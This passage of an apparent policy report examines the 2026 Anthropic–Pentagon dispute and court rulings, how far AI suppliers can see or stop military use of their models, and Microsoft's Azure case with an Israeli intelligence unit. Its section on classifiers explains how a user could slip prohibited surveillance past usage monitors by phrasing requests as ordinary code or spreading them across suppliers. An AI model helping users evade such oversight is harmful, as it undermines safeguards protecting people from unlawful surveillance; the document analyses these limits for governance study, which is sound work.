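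A law of this kind would change what the existing contracts allow without anyone renegotiating them. If Congress required a person to approve every lethal attack, having a model steer the armed drone alone would no longer be a "lawful use" under the terms of xAI, Google and Nvidia, and it would become a case where law "requires human control" under OpenAI's contract. Such a requirement would not affect the request involving phone data. To limit that, Congress would have to restrict what data the Pentagon may buy or how it may search the data it has bought.

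## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop two restrictions on the use of Claude. Anthropic refused, and within a week the government had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and labeled the company a risk to national security. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in California in August and losing in Washington in September. The rulings differed mainly because the courts applied different laws, although they also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted.

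### From GenAI.mil to an ultimatum

According to an August 2026 order by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, negotiations between Anthropic and the Pentagon began in fall 2025, when they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon demanded to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on keeping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

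From December 4 to March 4, Amodei and Under Secretary Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. Lin found that the private talks stayed respectful. In January, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic based its proposals on its knowledge of how Claude behaves and fails, and was not trying to second-guess how the military runs operations. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if the two sides could not agree.

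Both sides argued their positions in public. In January, Hegseth issued his "any lawful use" memorandum, and Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies. Amodei repeated the argument in a New York Times interview on February 12.

According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said in February that the department "has no interest" in either of the uses Anthropic prohibited: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was right, the restrictions would have had little effect on the military at the time. But unlike a press statement, a contract might bind the next defense secretary. The Pentagon objected to any supplier having a say over lawful operations, even if the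 supplier rarely used it.

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives. In an account the government did not dispute, Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, said Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise government systems. He also raised the possibility of obtaining Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires.

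These two threats are hard to reconcile. It would be strange to force a company to supply software for military systems while expecting it to sabotage them, though a government might well need a product and dislike the maker's terms. On February 26 Amodei publicly refused, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

### Four actions in five days

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would bar military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

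On March 3 Hegseth made formal designations under two statutes. The table shows what each of the four actions covered and what the courts had decided by the end of September.

| Action | What it covered | Court ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, February 27 | Use of Anthropic's products by all federal agencies | Lin ruled it illegal retaliation |
| Hegseth's announcement, February 27 | Any business between Anthropic and companies that work with the military | Lin ruled it illegal, and the government conceded that no statute allowed it |
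| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, March 3 | Supplies for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence and command | Lin set it aside |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, March 3 | Anthropic's products in the Pentagon's supply chain, including those that reach it through subcontractors | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

According to Anthropic's petition to the court (2026), the § 4713 designation took effect immediately and lasts until the defense secretary changes or ends it in writing. On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems.

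Anthropic filed both lawsuits on March 9. It needed two because § 4713 requires companies to file challenges directly in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Anthropic challenged the other actions in Lin's trial court. Appeals from that court go to the Ninth Circuit, so the D.C. Circuit never reviewed Lin's ruling and could not overturn it.

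On March 26 Lin temporarily blocked the actions before her, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to MeriTalk, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict.

### The Pentagon's reasons

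Michael set out the case against Anthropic in a four-page memorandum dated March 2. His main concern was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed one of its red lines. Even a small chance of such a disruption would matter, because a staff that had built its targeting or intelligence work around Claude could not replace it quickly.

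Michael's evidence that Anthropic might interfere consisted of the company's reported offer to grant exceptions to a red line by telephone and an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael wrote that the question "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the D.C. Circuit identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the court's opinion.

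The memorandum also warned that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data and could contain hidden biases or backdoors. By May the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, was emphasizing trust more, telling the D.C. Circuit that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's record gives this fear little support, since the company had loosened its policy for military work over two years and offered to loosen it further. But its leaders could still have changed their minds, and the Pentagon would have had no say in the decision.

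The best argument for the Pentagon's position is that a military faces uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses, even if no one suspects sabotage. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief on the government's side, responded the day after Lin's ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Thayer argued that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objected that Lin gave this uncertainty too little weight. The uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to prevent contractors from using Claude on tasks where the restrictions would never apply, such as checking a parts catalog.

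### Anthropic's answers

Anthropic replied that it could not do what Michael feared. It told the D.C. Circuit in April that once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, the company has no access to it and no "kill switch", according to *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026). The government submitted nothing to Lin that contradicted this claim.

Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. The evidence before Lin did not show whether Anthropic's question about the operation concerned the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job, and Michael did not identify anything that Anthropic had done to stop the use. A maker of military software has ordinary reasons to ask how a customer uses it, so the question alone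 is weak evidence of a threat.

The government's explanation changed during the lawsuit. On March 17, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers then wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might supply a secretly altered model in the future.

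Michael's emails also weaken the memorandum's case. On March 4, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." If the Pentagon replied that a signed contract would have removed the danger, it would contradict its lawyers, who told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever rights the contract gave the department. Hegseth had nevertheless been willing to settle for a signed contract on February 24.

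### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

The two statutes define the risk in similar but not identical words, and the differences decided much of the case.

| | § 3252, as Lin read it | § 4713, as the D.C. Circuit majority read it |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | "Manipulate" a product's design or operation |
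| Bad motive needed | Yes | No |
| Anthropic covered | No | Yes |

Lin concluded that § 3252 deals with covert acts such as hidden code, not with a company openly stating its terms. Lin noted that many suppliers of military software could insert a hidden function, and that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and publicly explained why it refused the Pentagon's terms.

Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time. The law requires the secretary to explain to Congress which milder measures the department considered, but Hegseth's letters did not discuss any, although the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude instead. Michael finished the memorandum one business day after Hegseth had publicly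 ordered the designation, which suggested to Lin that the reasons came after the decision.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Their argument depends on how developers make new models. If Anthropic trained the next Claude to refuse to choose targets unless a person was involved, the training would shape the product's design and deny the Pentagon a function it might lawfully want. Under the majority's reading, that would be manipulation even if Anthropic announced it in advance.

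This reasoning also applies to Anthropic's point about the kill switch. The company may be unable to alter the version of Claude that the Pentagon already has, but Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The Pentagon will need newer models, and Anthropic decides how to train them.

Both courts were right about the technology. An installed model does not change, but a new version behaves as its developer trained it to. The courts differed over how much the Pentagon could do about a new version. Lin stressed that the department tests each one and chooses when to install it, so it could keep using the old model while it investigated. The majority thought the old model would soon be of little use. The pace of AI development supports the majority on this point, but it is at least as good a reason to have a second supplier as to exclude Anthropic.

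The majority's reading is also very broad, because every developer shapes its models through training. Bot Mutiny reported that the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. On milder measures, the majority accepted Hegseth's preference for "a clean break" over the delay and expense of examining each contractor's use of Claude.

### Punishment for speech or for a refusal

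The courts disagreed more directly over the First Amendment, which prohibits the government from punishing people for protected speech. Both accepted that Anthropic's statements about AI safety were protected and that the government had harmed the company, but they differed on whether the statements caused the harm.

Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) includes a passage in which Katsas relied on the timeline. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, even though the company had argued for limits on AI since its founding. The department kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay and acted only when Anthropic finally turned down the contract term. Katsas acknowledged the insults in Hegseth's February 27 post but read the post as a complaint about the refusal.

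Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same events. The restrictions had existed for as long as the speech had. The Pentagon had accepted them for two years and had granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Nobody in the government raised a supply chain risk until the argument became public. In his memorandum, Michael then cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown.

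The timing cannot show whether the Pentagon was responding to Amodei's refusal of the term or to his criticism of it, because he did both in the same public statement on February 26. The memorandum is better evidence because it lists both the contract terms and the press coverage as reasons. It supports Lin's finding that speech was part of the motive, but it does not show what the Pentagon would have done if Anthropic had refused in private.

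The two courts assigned the burden of proof differently, which matters when the evidence is mixed because the side with the burden is more likely to lose. Under the test Lin used, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motivating factor, and the government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech. The D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that the speech caused the exclusion.

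Lin was also judging broader actions than the D.C. Circuit was. A secretary who wants to protect military systems has a reason to remove a supplier from them, but no obvious reason to stop a military caterer from using Claude for its wedding business. The announcement covering all commercial activity looks much more like a punishment than the exclusion that the D.C. Circuit reviewed does.

The courts split again over whether the Pentagon should have let Anthropic respond before acting. Lin held that it should have, relying partly on an August ruling by the D.C. Circuit in favor of Hesai, a company the Pentagon had labeled a Chinese military company. Anthropic could have explained early on that it had no access to installed models. The D.C. Circuit majority held that the need for speed justified acting first. It added that the lack of notice under § 4713 did no harm, because Anthropic received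 the Pentagon's materials on March 19, replied, and still failed to persuade Hegseth, who rejected its request on June 3. The argument about harm is not very convincing, because Hegseth had already announced on February 27 that "This decision is final". The June rejection is therefore weak evidence of what an earlier hearing would have achieved.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had read "manipulate" in isolation. The definition in § 4713 lists it with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and judges often interpret a general word in a list by the words around it. Henderson concluded that "manipulate" covers only subversive and deceptive acts, and that Congress did not mean to include a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

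In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words give a different picture of the threats it had in mind. The majority can answer that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law used "an adversary", and that a court should give the change some effect. But the change concerns who can pose a risk. A careless or bribed employee of a friendly company could sabotage a system without being an adversary, so "any person" can be broad even if "manipulate" is narrow.

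Henderson also argued that the company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Reason noted that the dissent did not reach the First Amendment question because Henderson decided that the statute did not authorize the exclusion.

### What suppliers and contractors can still refuse

Anthropic kept its two restrictions but lost its Pentagon business by refusing to drop them. Hegseth never carried out the threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the government can force a developer to supply a model without limits. Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from seeking the same uses from other developers, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Hegseth's post.

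Anthropic stood to lose much more than one contract. It told Lin that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Its own Pentagon award was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times that annual amount, so most of the feared damage would have come from other customers. Before Lin's March order, more than 100 business customers had contacted the company with doubts, and one partner had switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a non-defense agency.

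Lin's rulings removed much of that pressure. Civilian agencies no longer have to obey Trump's order, and contractors may do business with Anthropic that is unrelated to Pentagon work. The remaining designation restricts defense contractors' use of Claude for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). An aircraft maker can probably use Claude to answer airline customers, but it probably can't use Claude in software it delivers to the Air Force.

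The line is harder to draw for work that Claude only helped to produce. An engineer at the same company might have used Claude in January to write part of a maintenance manual that the Air Force receives in June. The company could remove Claude from the engineer's laptop in minutes but might not be able to find every paragraph it helped write. Trade associations told Lin that their members had no clear guidance on cases like this.

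Other suppliers have reason to worry about the D.C. Circuit's definition. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the decision troubling and warns of more uncertainty for contractors. CCIA, a technology trade association, had backed Anthropic in court, so its view is unsurprising, but the logic of the ruling supports it. If a company that sells digital maps blurred hospitals in every new edition and the Pentagon wanted them shown, the majority's reading could make the blurring a supply chain risk, even if the company had done it openly for years.

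The same interpretation could apply to companies that now have good relations with the Pentagon. OpenAI's contract also sets limits, and its safeguards affect what its models will do. Hegseth accepted OpenAI's terms and has no apparent reason to act against them, but a later secretary might. The ruling would make OpenAI's limits harder to defend in court.

Even a complete victory in court would not have put Claude on GenAI.mil. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its supplier, and the March order expressly did not require the Pentagon to use Anthropic's products. A supplier can therefore hope that a court will protect it from being blacklisted, but it cannot use the courts to make a ministry accept its restrictions.

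### Removing Claude while adopting Mythos

The 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products passed at the start of September. Vincent reported that month that the Pentagon was on track to finish moving its classified AI work to other suppliers by October, about a month late. The delay suggests that replacing a model on classified networks is slow even when senior leaders order it, which gives some support to Michael's worry about depending on one supplier.

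The government was adopting another Anthropic model at the same time. On April 7, five weeks after the designations, the company announced that it would make its new model, Mythos, available for defensive cybersecurity work. It briefed senior officials, gave government partners access and committed resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers. On April 17, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. According to news reports that Anthropic submitted to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying the model.

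The National Security Agency belongs to the Pentagon, so part of the department was reportedly adopting an Anthropic model, Mythos, while the rest was removing one. Lin considered this inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, and the government offered no evidence to explain it. One possible explanation is that the risks differ. If Anthropic withdrew a model that searches for software flaws, the agency would find fewer flaws that week, whereas people could die if a model were lost during a raid. But Michael's memorandum also warned of hidden backdoors, which would be dangerous in a spy agency. The use of Mythos therefore weakens the broad claim that Anthropic is a hostile company more than the narrower claim that the military should not depend on it in combat.

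### The appeals

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case en banc, meaning before all its active judges, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported that the company argued the panel's decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request.

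By November 20, the court had not decided whether to take the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would, pointing to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. These cases show that such reversals can happen, but the odds also depend on how many similar requests the court turned down.

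The California case is unfinished too. The government had appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios expected an appeal against the August ruling as well (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin about retaliation, two federal appeals courts would disagree about Hegseth's motives, giving the Supreme Court a reason to step in.

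If the full D.C. Circuit adopted Henderson's reading, the Pentagon could still keep Claude off its own networks by not buying it. Contractors could probably use Claude on Pentagon work again, unless the Pentagon wrote a ban into their contracts and could defend it under ordinary purchasing rules.

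## What a supplier can see or stop after delivery

A supplier's control after delivery depends mainly on where its model runs. A company that runs the model itself can examine requests as they arrive and cut off a customer that breaks the contract. If the company hands over a copy, it has to rely on the ministry or a contractor to learn what staff do with the model.

| | OpenAI's classified cloud | Claude Gov | Model hosted by a ministry |
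|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees prompts | OpenAI's software, and perhaps its cleared staff | The Pentagon, but not Anthropic | The ministry |
| Who runs filters | OpenAI | Monitoring software records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see | The ministry, if it wants any |
| Who installs new versions | Presumably OpenAI, with the Pentagon's approval | The Pentagon and cloud providers, after testing | The ministry |
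| Who can end service | Either side | The Pentagon. Anthropic can only withhold later versions | The ministry |

### OpenAI's cloud

OpenAI's February 2026 agreement for classified networks is cloud-only, so staff send requests to a model on remote servers and never receive a copy of it. OpenAI runs what it calls a safety stack around the model, including classifiers that sort requests or answers into categories such as harmless and suspicious. The company can update the classifiers itself, and says the arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It also promised not to supply models without safety training. Engineers with security clearances help government users, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop".

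OpenAI did not say in the announcement what those researchers see. They might read the requests that a classifier flags or receive only a daily count. A count of 50 flagged requests could mean 50 attempts at illegal surveillance or 50 harmless questions containing alarming words, and only someone who reads the requests can tell which.

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government violated its terms, but it would first need evidence its executives are allowed to hear. A cleared researcher who found a prohibited search in a secret transcript could not describe it to an uncleared colleague. OpenAI could have some senior managers cleared, but they would still need the government's permission to see the material.

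Running the classifiers gives OpenAI more influence over daily use than Anthropic had. Under Secretary Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might change Claude's behavior in the middle of an operation, which Anthropic had no technical means to do. OpenAI can at least make its classifiers stricter, and if the classifiers block requests, an officer could be refused an answer that the system gave the day before. The Pentagon had accepted OpenAI's arrangement three days before Michael finished the memorandum. Unless unpublished terms limit when OpenAI can make such changes, the Pentagon accepted a risk from OpenAI similar to the one it held against Anthropic.

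### When the purpose is not in the text

A classifier can recognize surveillance when the request states its purpose, such as when an analyst asks for a list of Americans who attended a protest. But the same analyst could ask for a program that sorts a table of phone numbers by place and time, then run it on purchased location data on an office computer. The model would never receive the data, and the classifier would receive only a request for ordinary software, which a supply officer might want for tracking trucks.

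A classifier cannot distinguish lawful from prohibited requests by their wording if both kinds of user would write exactly the same words. If one in 1,000 such requests serves a prohibited purpose, the chance that a given request does is still one in 1,000 after the classifier has processed it. To do better, the classifier needs other information, such as the user's office, earlier requests or attached files.

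Even when the wording gives clues, most alarms are likely to be false. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 requests are prohibited, and a classifier catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 90 prohibited requests and 999 permitted ones, so about one alarm in twelve would be correct. Checking all 1,089 at ten minutes each would take about 180 hours, and the checker might still have to ask the user what the request was for.

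Linking requests over time would reveal some patterns that single requests don't show. One question about a man's movements could be part of a foreign intelligence case, but two hundred similar questions in a week, each about a different person who visited the same mosque, look like monitoring of the mosque. To detect this, OpenAI's software would have to keep a history for each user or office, and the Pentagon would have to let it store that record of classified work. A user could still avoid detection by spreading the questions across several suppliers' models.

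OpenAI's cleared engineers may be more useful than its classifiers for overseeing how its models are used, because an engineer who helps an office build a tool usually learns what the tool is for. But the engineers can see only the offices they help, and they have a reason to stay on good terms with those offices.

### Claude Gov on other companies' servers

Anthropic's control over Claude Gov ends when it hands the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company cannot see prompts or change an installed model, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each replacement.

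Although Anthropic cannot shut off the service, the partner company that operates the servers presumably could, and the Pentagon could certainly remove it.

Civilian agencies showed in February how quickly a customer can stop using a model. On the day of President Trump's order, the General Services Administration suspended Claude on USAi, its AI service for federal agencies, and the government's personnel office blocked access. The Treasury removed Claude from its systems within a week. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days. Blocking a website takes minutes, but replacing a model built into intelligence software takes longer because staff must first find and test another one.

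It was less clear whether Anthropic was free to leave. It had offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers, so the two sides never tested what would happen if it stopped providing its services. But Hegseth announced that the company "will continue to provide" them for up to six months, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during that time. Withholding the next version of a model now carries a legal risk too, because, as CCIA notes, the D.C. Circuit reads the supply chain law so that to "deny" a function means only "to decline to grant or allow" it.

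An inspector inside the government could still use the recorded risk scores. They could sort a month of prompts by score, read the top 300, and then read another 300 chosen at random to see what the scores had missed. This would check how staff use the model without showing Anthropic anything secret. But the inspector would have to want to enforce the prohibitions, which came from Anthropic rather than the department.

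The supplier can still ask, but Michael treated an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor as a sign of risk. If the supplier cannot see what customers do and suffers for asking, it has no practical way to find out whether they are following the contract. A contract could make such questions routine by naming an official to answer them or by requiring an official to sign a statement of compliance every year. The official could sign a false statement, but would be accountable for it.

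### Models that a ministry hosts itself

In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with the French company Mistral AI. The agreement sets the terms for later orders. According to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026), those who may use the models include the armed forces, the ministry's own departments, the Atomic Energy Commission, the aerospace research office and the navy's hydrographic service.

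The French Ministry of the Armed Forces' agreement with Mistral AI runs for three years from December 2025 and is meant to speed up data analysis, staff work and operational decisions, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, oversees it. The ministry had already announced in March 2025 that AMIAD had signed a protocol with Mistral to bring the two closer together.

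Mistral said its products would run on "France's own infrastructure, ensuring full control over critical data and technologies", Marchandon reported for Reuters. On such a system the ministry can keep every prompt to itself, set its own filters and decide when to install a new version. Mistral also plans to fine-tune its models for the ministry. Engineers doing that work will see the training examples, but this would not let them read what officers type later.

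Local hosting protects France against a foreign company or government cutting off its access to the models, but it does little to protect anyone against misuse by the ministry, because it removes the supplier's ability to notice. Mistral may learn something about how the ministry uses its models by working alongside ministry staff. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) describes joint research on robotics, embedded systems and models that handle images as well as text. A company that works this closely with its customer has better information than one that only delivers model files, but it also has more business to lose by objecting.

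In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the military's Academy of Military Science, had built a tool called ChatBIT on an early version of Meta's Llama to process intelligence and support operational decisions. Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorized. It could not cut off the researchers' access by closing an account, because they had their own copy of the model. The evidence was a research paper, which does not establish that military units used the tool.

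In March 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that a Chinese military hospital had installed a DeepSeek model called R1-70B on local servers to suggest treatment plans to doctors. DeepSeek's full R1 model is much larger, so the name probably refers to a smaller version that DeepSeek made by training one of Meta's Llama models on R1's answers. If so, Meta's ban on military use arguably covers the hospital, though its doctors may never have known that an American company's model was involved.

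#### What a license can do

A license for a downloadable model permits someone to use the files under certain conditions. Someone who breaks the conditions loses the permission, and the developer can sue, but the files keep working. To enforce its ban against a military user, Meta would have to find out about the use, prove it, and persuade a court with power over the user to act. It has little prospect of doing that in China.

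Meta could far more realistically sue an American contractor than the Chinese military for breaching Llama's license. A company like Scale AI has assets that a court can reach and customers who might object to a breach, so it had good reason to want Meta's permission before adapting Llama for military planning. Until Meta gave that permission in November 2024, the license was probably a bigger obstacle to law-abiding US contractors than to the Chinese military.

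Some licenses do not restrict use. DeepSeek released the full R1 under the MIT license, which lets people use the files for any purpose if they keep the copyright notice. A ministry that downloads R1 needs no exception for military work and makes no enforceable promise about its use of the model.

### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled storage and AI services that an Israeli military unit was using on its Azure cloud. The case is only partly about language models, but it is useful evidence of what a cloud company can learn about a military customer, because Microsoft described two investigations of the same ministry that reached different results.

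#### The first review

Microsoft (2025) published the result of its first review in May 2025, after employees and outsiders had raised concerns about reports from Gaza. The company and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. They found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's technology to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defense ministry had broken the terms of service. Microsoft added that it could not see how customers use software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

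#### What prompted the second

Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025) recounts that on August 6 The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call published a joint investigation into the use of Azure by Unit 8200, the Israeli military's elite intelligence unit. According to Amnesty International, the investigation found that the unit used Azure to store recordings of millions of calls by civilians in Gaza and the West Bank, which it could play back and analyze.

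Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Nine days after the article, the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical consultants, to investigate.

#### Bills without contents

Microsoft's investigators used the company's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and did not open the ministry's files. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on September 25 that the company does not access customers' content in such an investigation. The company's records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled certain subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services.

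Records like these show how much data a customer stores, but not what the data contains. One hour of speech at ordinary telephone quality takes up about 29 megabytes, so a bill for 1,000 terabytes could be for almost 35 million hours of phone calls, but it could equally be for drone video or backup copies of office files. An investigator needs other evidence, such as a witness or an email about the project, to connect the bill to surveillance.

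Smith acknowledged that some of the Guardian's sources were outside Microsoft and had information the company "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". The first review may have failed partly because it focused mainly on targeting and harm, although it also looked for breaches of the terms and found none. Microsoft described the new allegations as more precise, and its records became much more informative once investigators knew which unit and kind of data to look for.

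Smith's explanation also suggests that Microsoft was limited less by a technical barrier than by its promise to customers not to look at their data. Keeping that promise made it hard for Microsoft to know whether it was keeping its promise to the public not to support mass surveillance. It could not easily drop the promise to customers, because few defense ministries would store secrets with a company that reserved the right to read them.

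#### What changed afterwards

The unit lost the disabled services, but Microsoft still supplied the ministry with software, cloud and AI services, according to its final report on the case, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Microsoft had discussed the suspension with the ministry and given it a chance to show that its use of the services was permitted.

According to the same document, press reports at the time indicated that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. The ministry had 50 days to do so between the Guardian's article and Microsoft's announcement, and copying 1,000 terabytes over a connection of ten gigabits per second would take a little over nine days. Microsoft ended its part in storing the data, but the surveillance could continue elsewhere.

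Cutting off service quickly would have had more effect if staff had been using a hosted model every day. An archive is still valuable after it is moved elsewhere, but an office that loses access to a hosted model keeps only its prompts and past answers. OpenAI could therefore do more damage by ending service than Microsoft did, and a ministry might avoid depending on OpenAI for that reason.

Davies and Abraham reported in June 2026 that Microsoft would tighten its controls on work with national security agencies (*Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*). The company promised stricter reviews before signing national security contracts, periodic reviews as projects change, clearer guidance for employees and a way for them to report concerns anonymously. It also said it would examine how it manages employees' security clearances outside the United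 States. These steps might uncover a problem earlier, especially if a small storage contract grows into something else, but they would not let Microsoft read what a military customer stores.

### Who else can check

Auditors can only examine the records they are given. Covington had legal skill and access to Microsoft's business records, but Microsoft was its client and decided what to publish. In May 2026, the digital rights group EFF, Amnesty and three other organizations asked Microsoft to release the findings. The summary that followed confirms the ministry's use of storage and AI but omits how much storage it bought and which AI services it used. The summary also does not mention the reported firing of Microsoft's general manager in Israel, and EFF complained that outsiders had to guess whether the firing was connected to the investigation.

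A government auditor could examine much more. A defense ministry's own inspector, for example, can read prompts and question the officers who wrote them, wherever the model runs. However, the inspector may not be independent, because they may report to the minister whose policy is in question.

Legislators are more independent and can hear secret testimony. As a group, they can demand documents and withhold money, but Senator Warren, acting alone, could only ask the Pentagon for the texts of its AI agreements. Legislators also depend on what a ministry chooses to tell them. In his letters to Congress about excluding Anthropic, for example, Hegseth did not say which milder measures he had considered.

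Journalists can investigate without permission from the supplier or the ministry, and in the Israeli case they found what Microsoft's first review had missed. But they depend on people willing to talk, so reporting works best where sources and newspapers have some legal protection. A Chinese officer who revealed how a unit used DeepSeek would run a much greater risk than a Microsoft engineer who talked to a reporter. Publishing can also warn the customer before the supplier acts.

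Lawsuits sometimes reveal information that is unavailable elsewhere. Anthropic described Claude Gov's hidden risk scores in sworn evidence because it needed to prove that it could not interfere with the model. It might never have published those details otherwise.

Employees can apply pressure even without inside information. In August 2025, Microsoft workers, former workers and local activists set up a protest camp at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington. The next month, Smith announced the shut-off in a message to employees and acknowledged that many of them cared about the subject. But their influence had limits. KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reported that the organizers were still calling on the company to end its work with the Israeli military. In the American dispute, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their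 personal capacities supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor.

The employees who know most about a military project are often the least free to discuss it. An engineer with an Israeli security clearance might learn what a unit stores on Azure, but Israeli law might forbid the engineer to tell Microsoft. Microsoft's decision to review how it handles clearances suggests that it recognizes this conflict. An anonymous reporting channel would not remove the conflict, because disclosing a secret anonymously can still be a crime.

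The conflict is even worse when a ministry hosts its own model, because nearly everyone who can see the prompts works for the ministry. An analyst who objects to a search may have to complain to the officer who ordered it.

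## Where support work becomes part of combat

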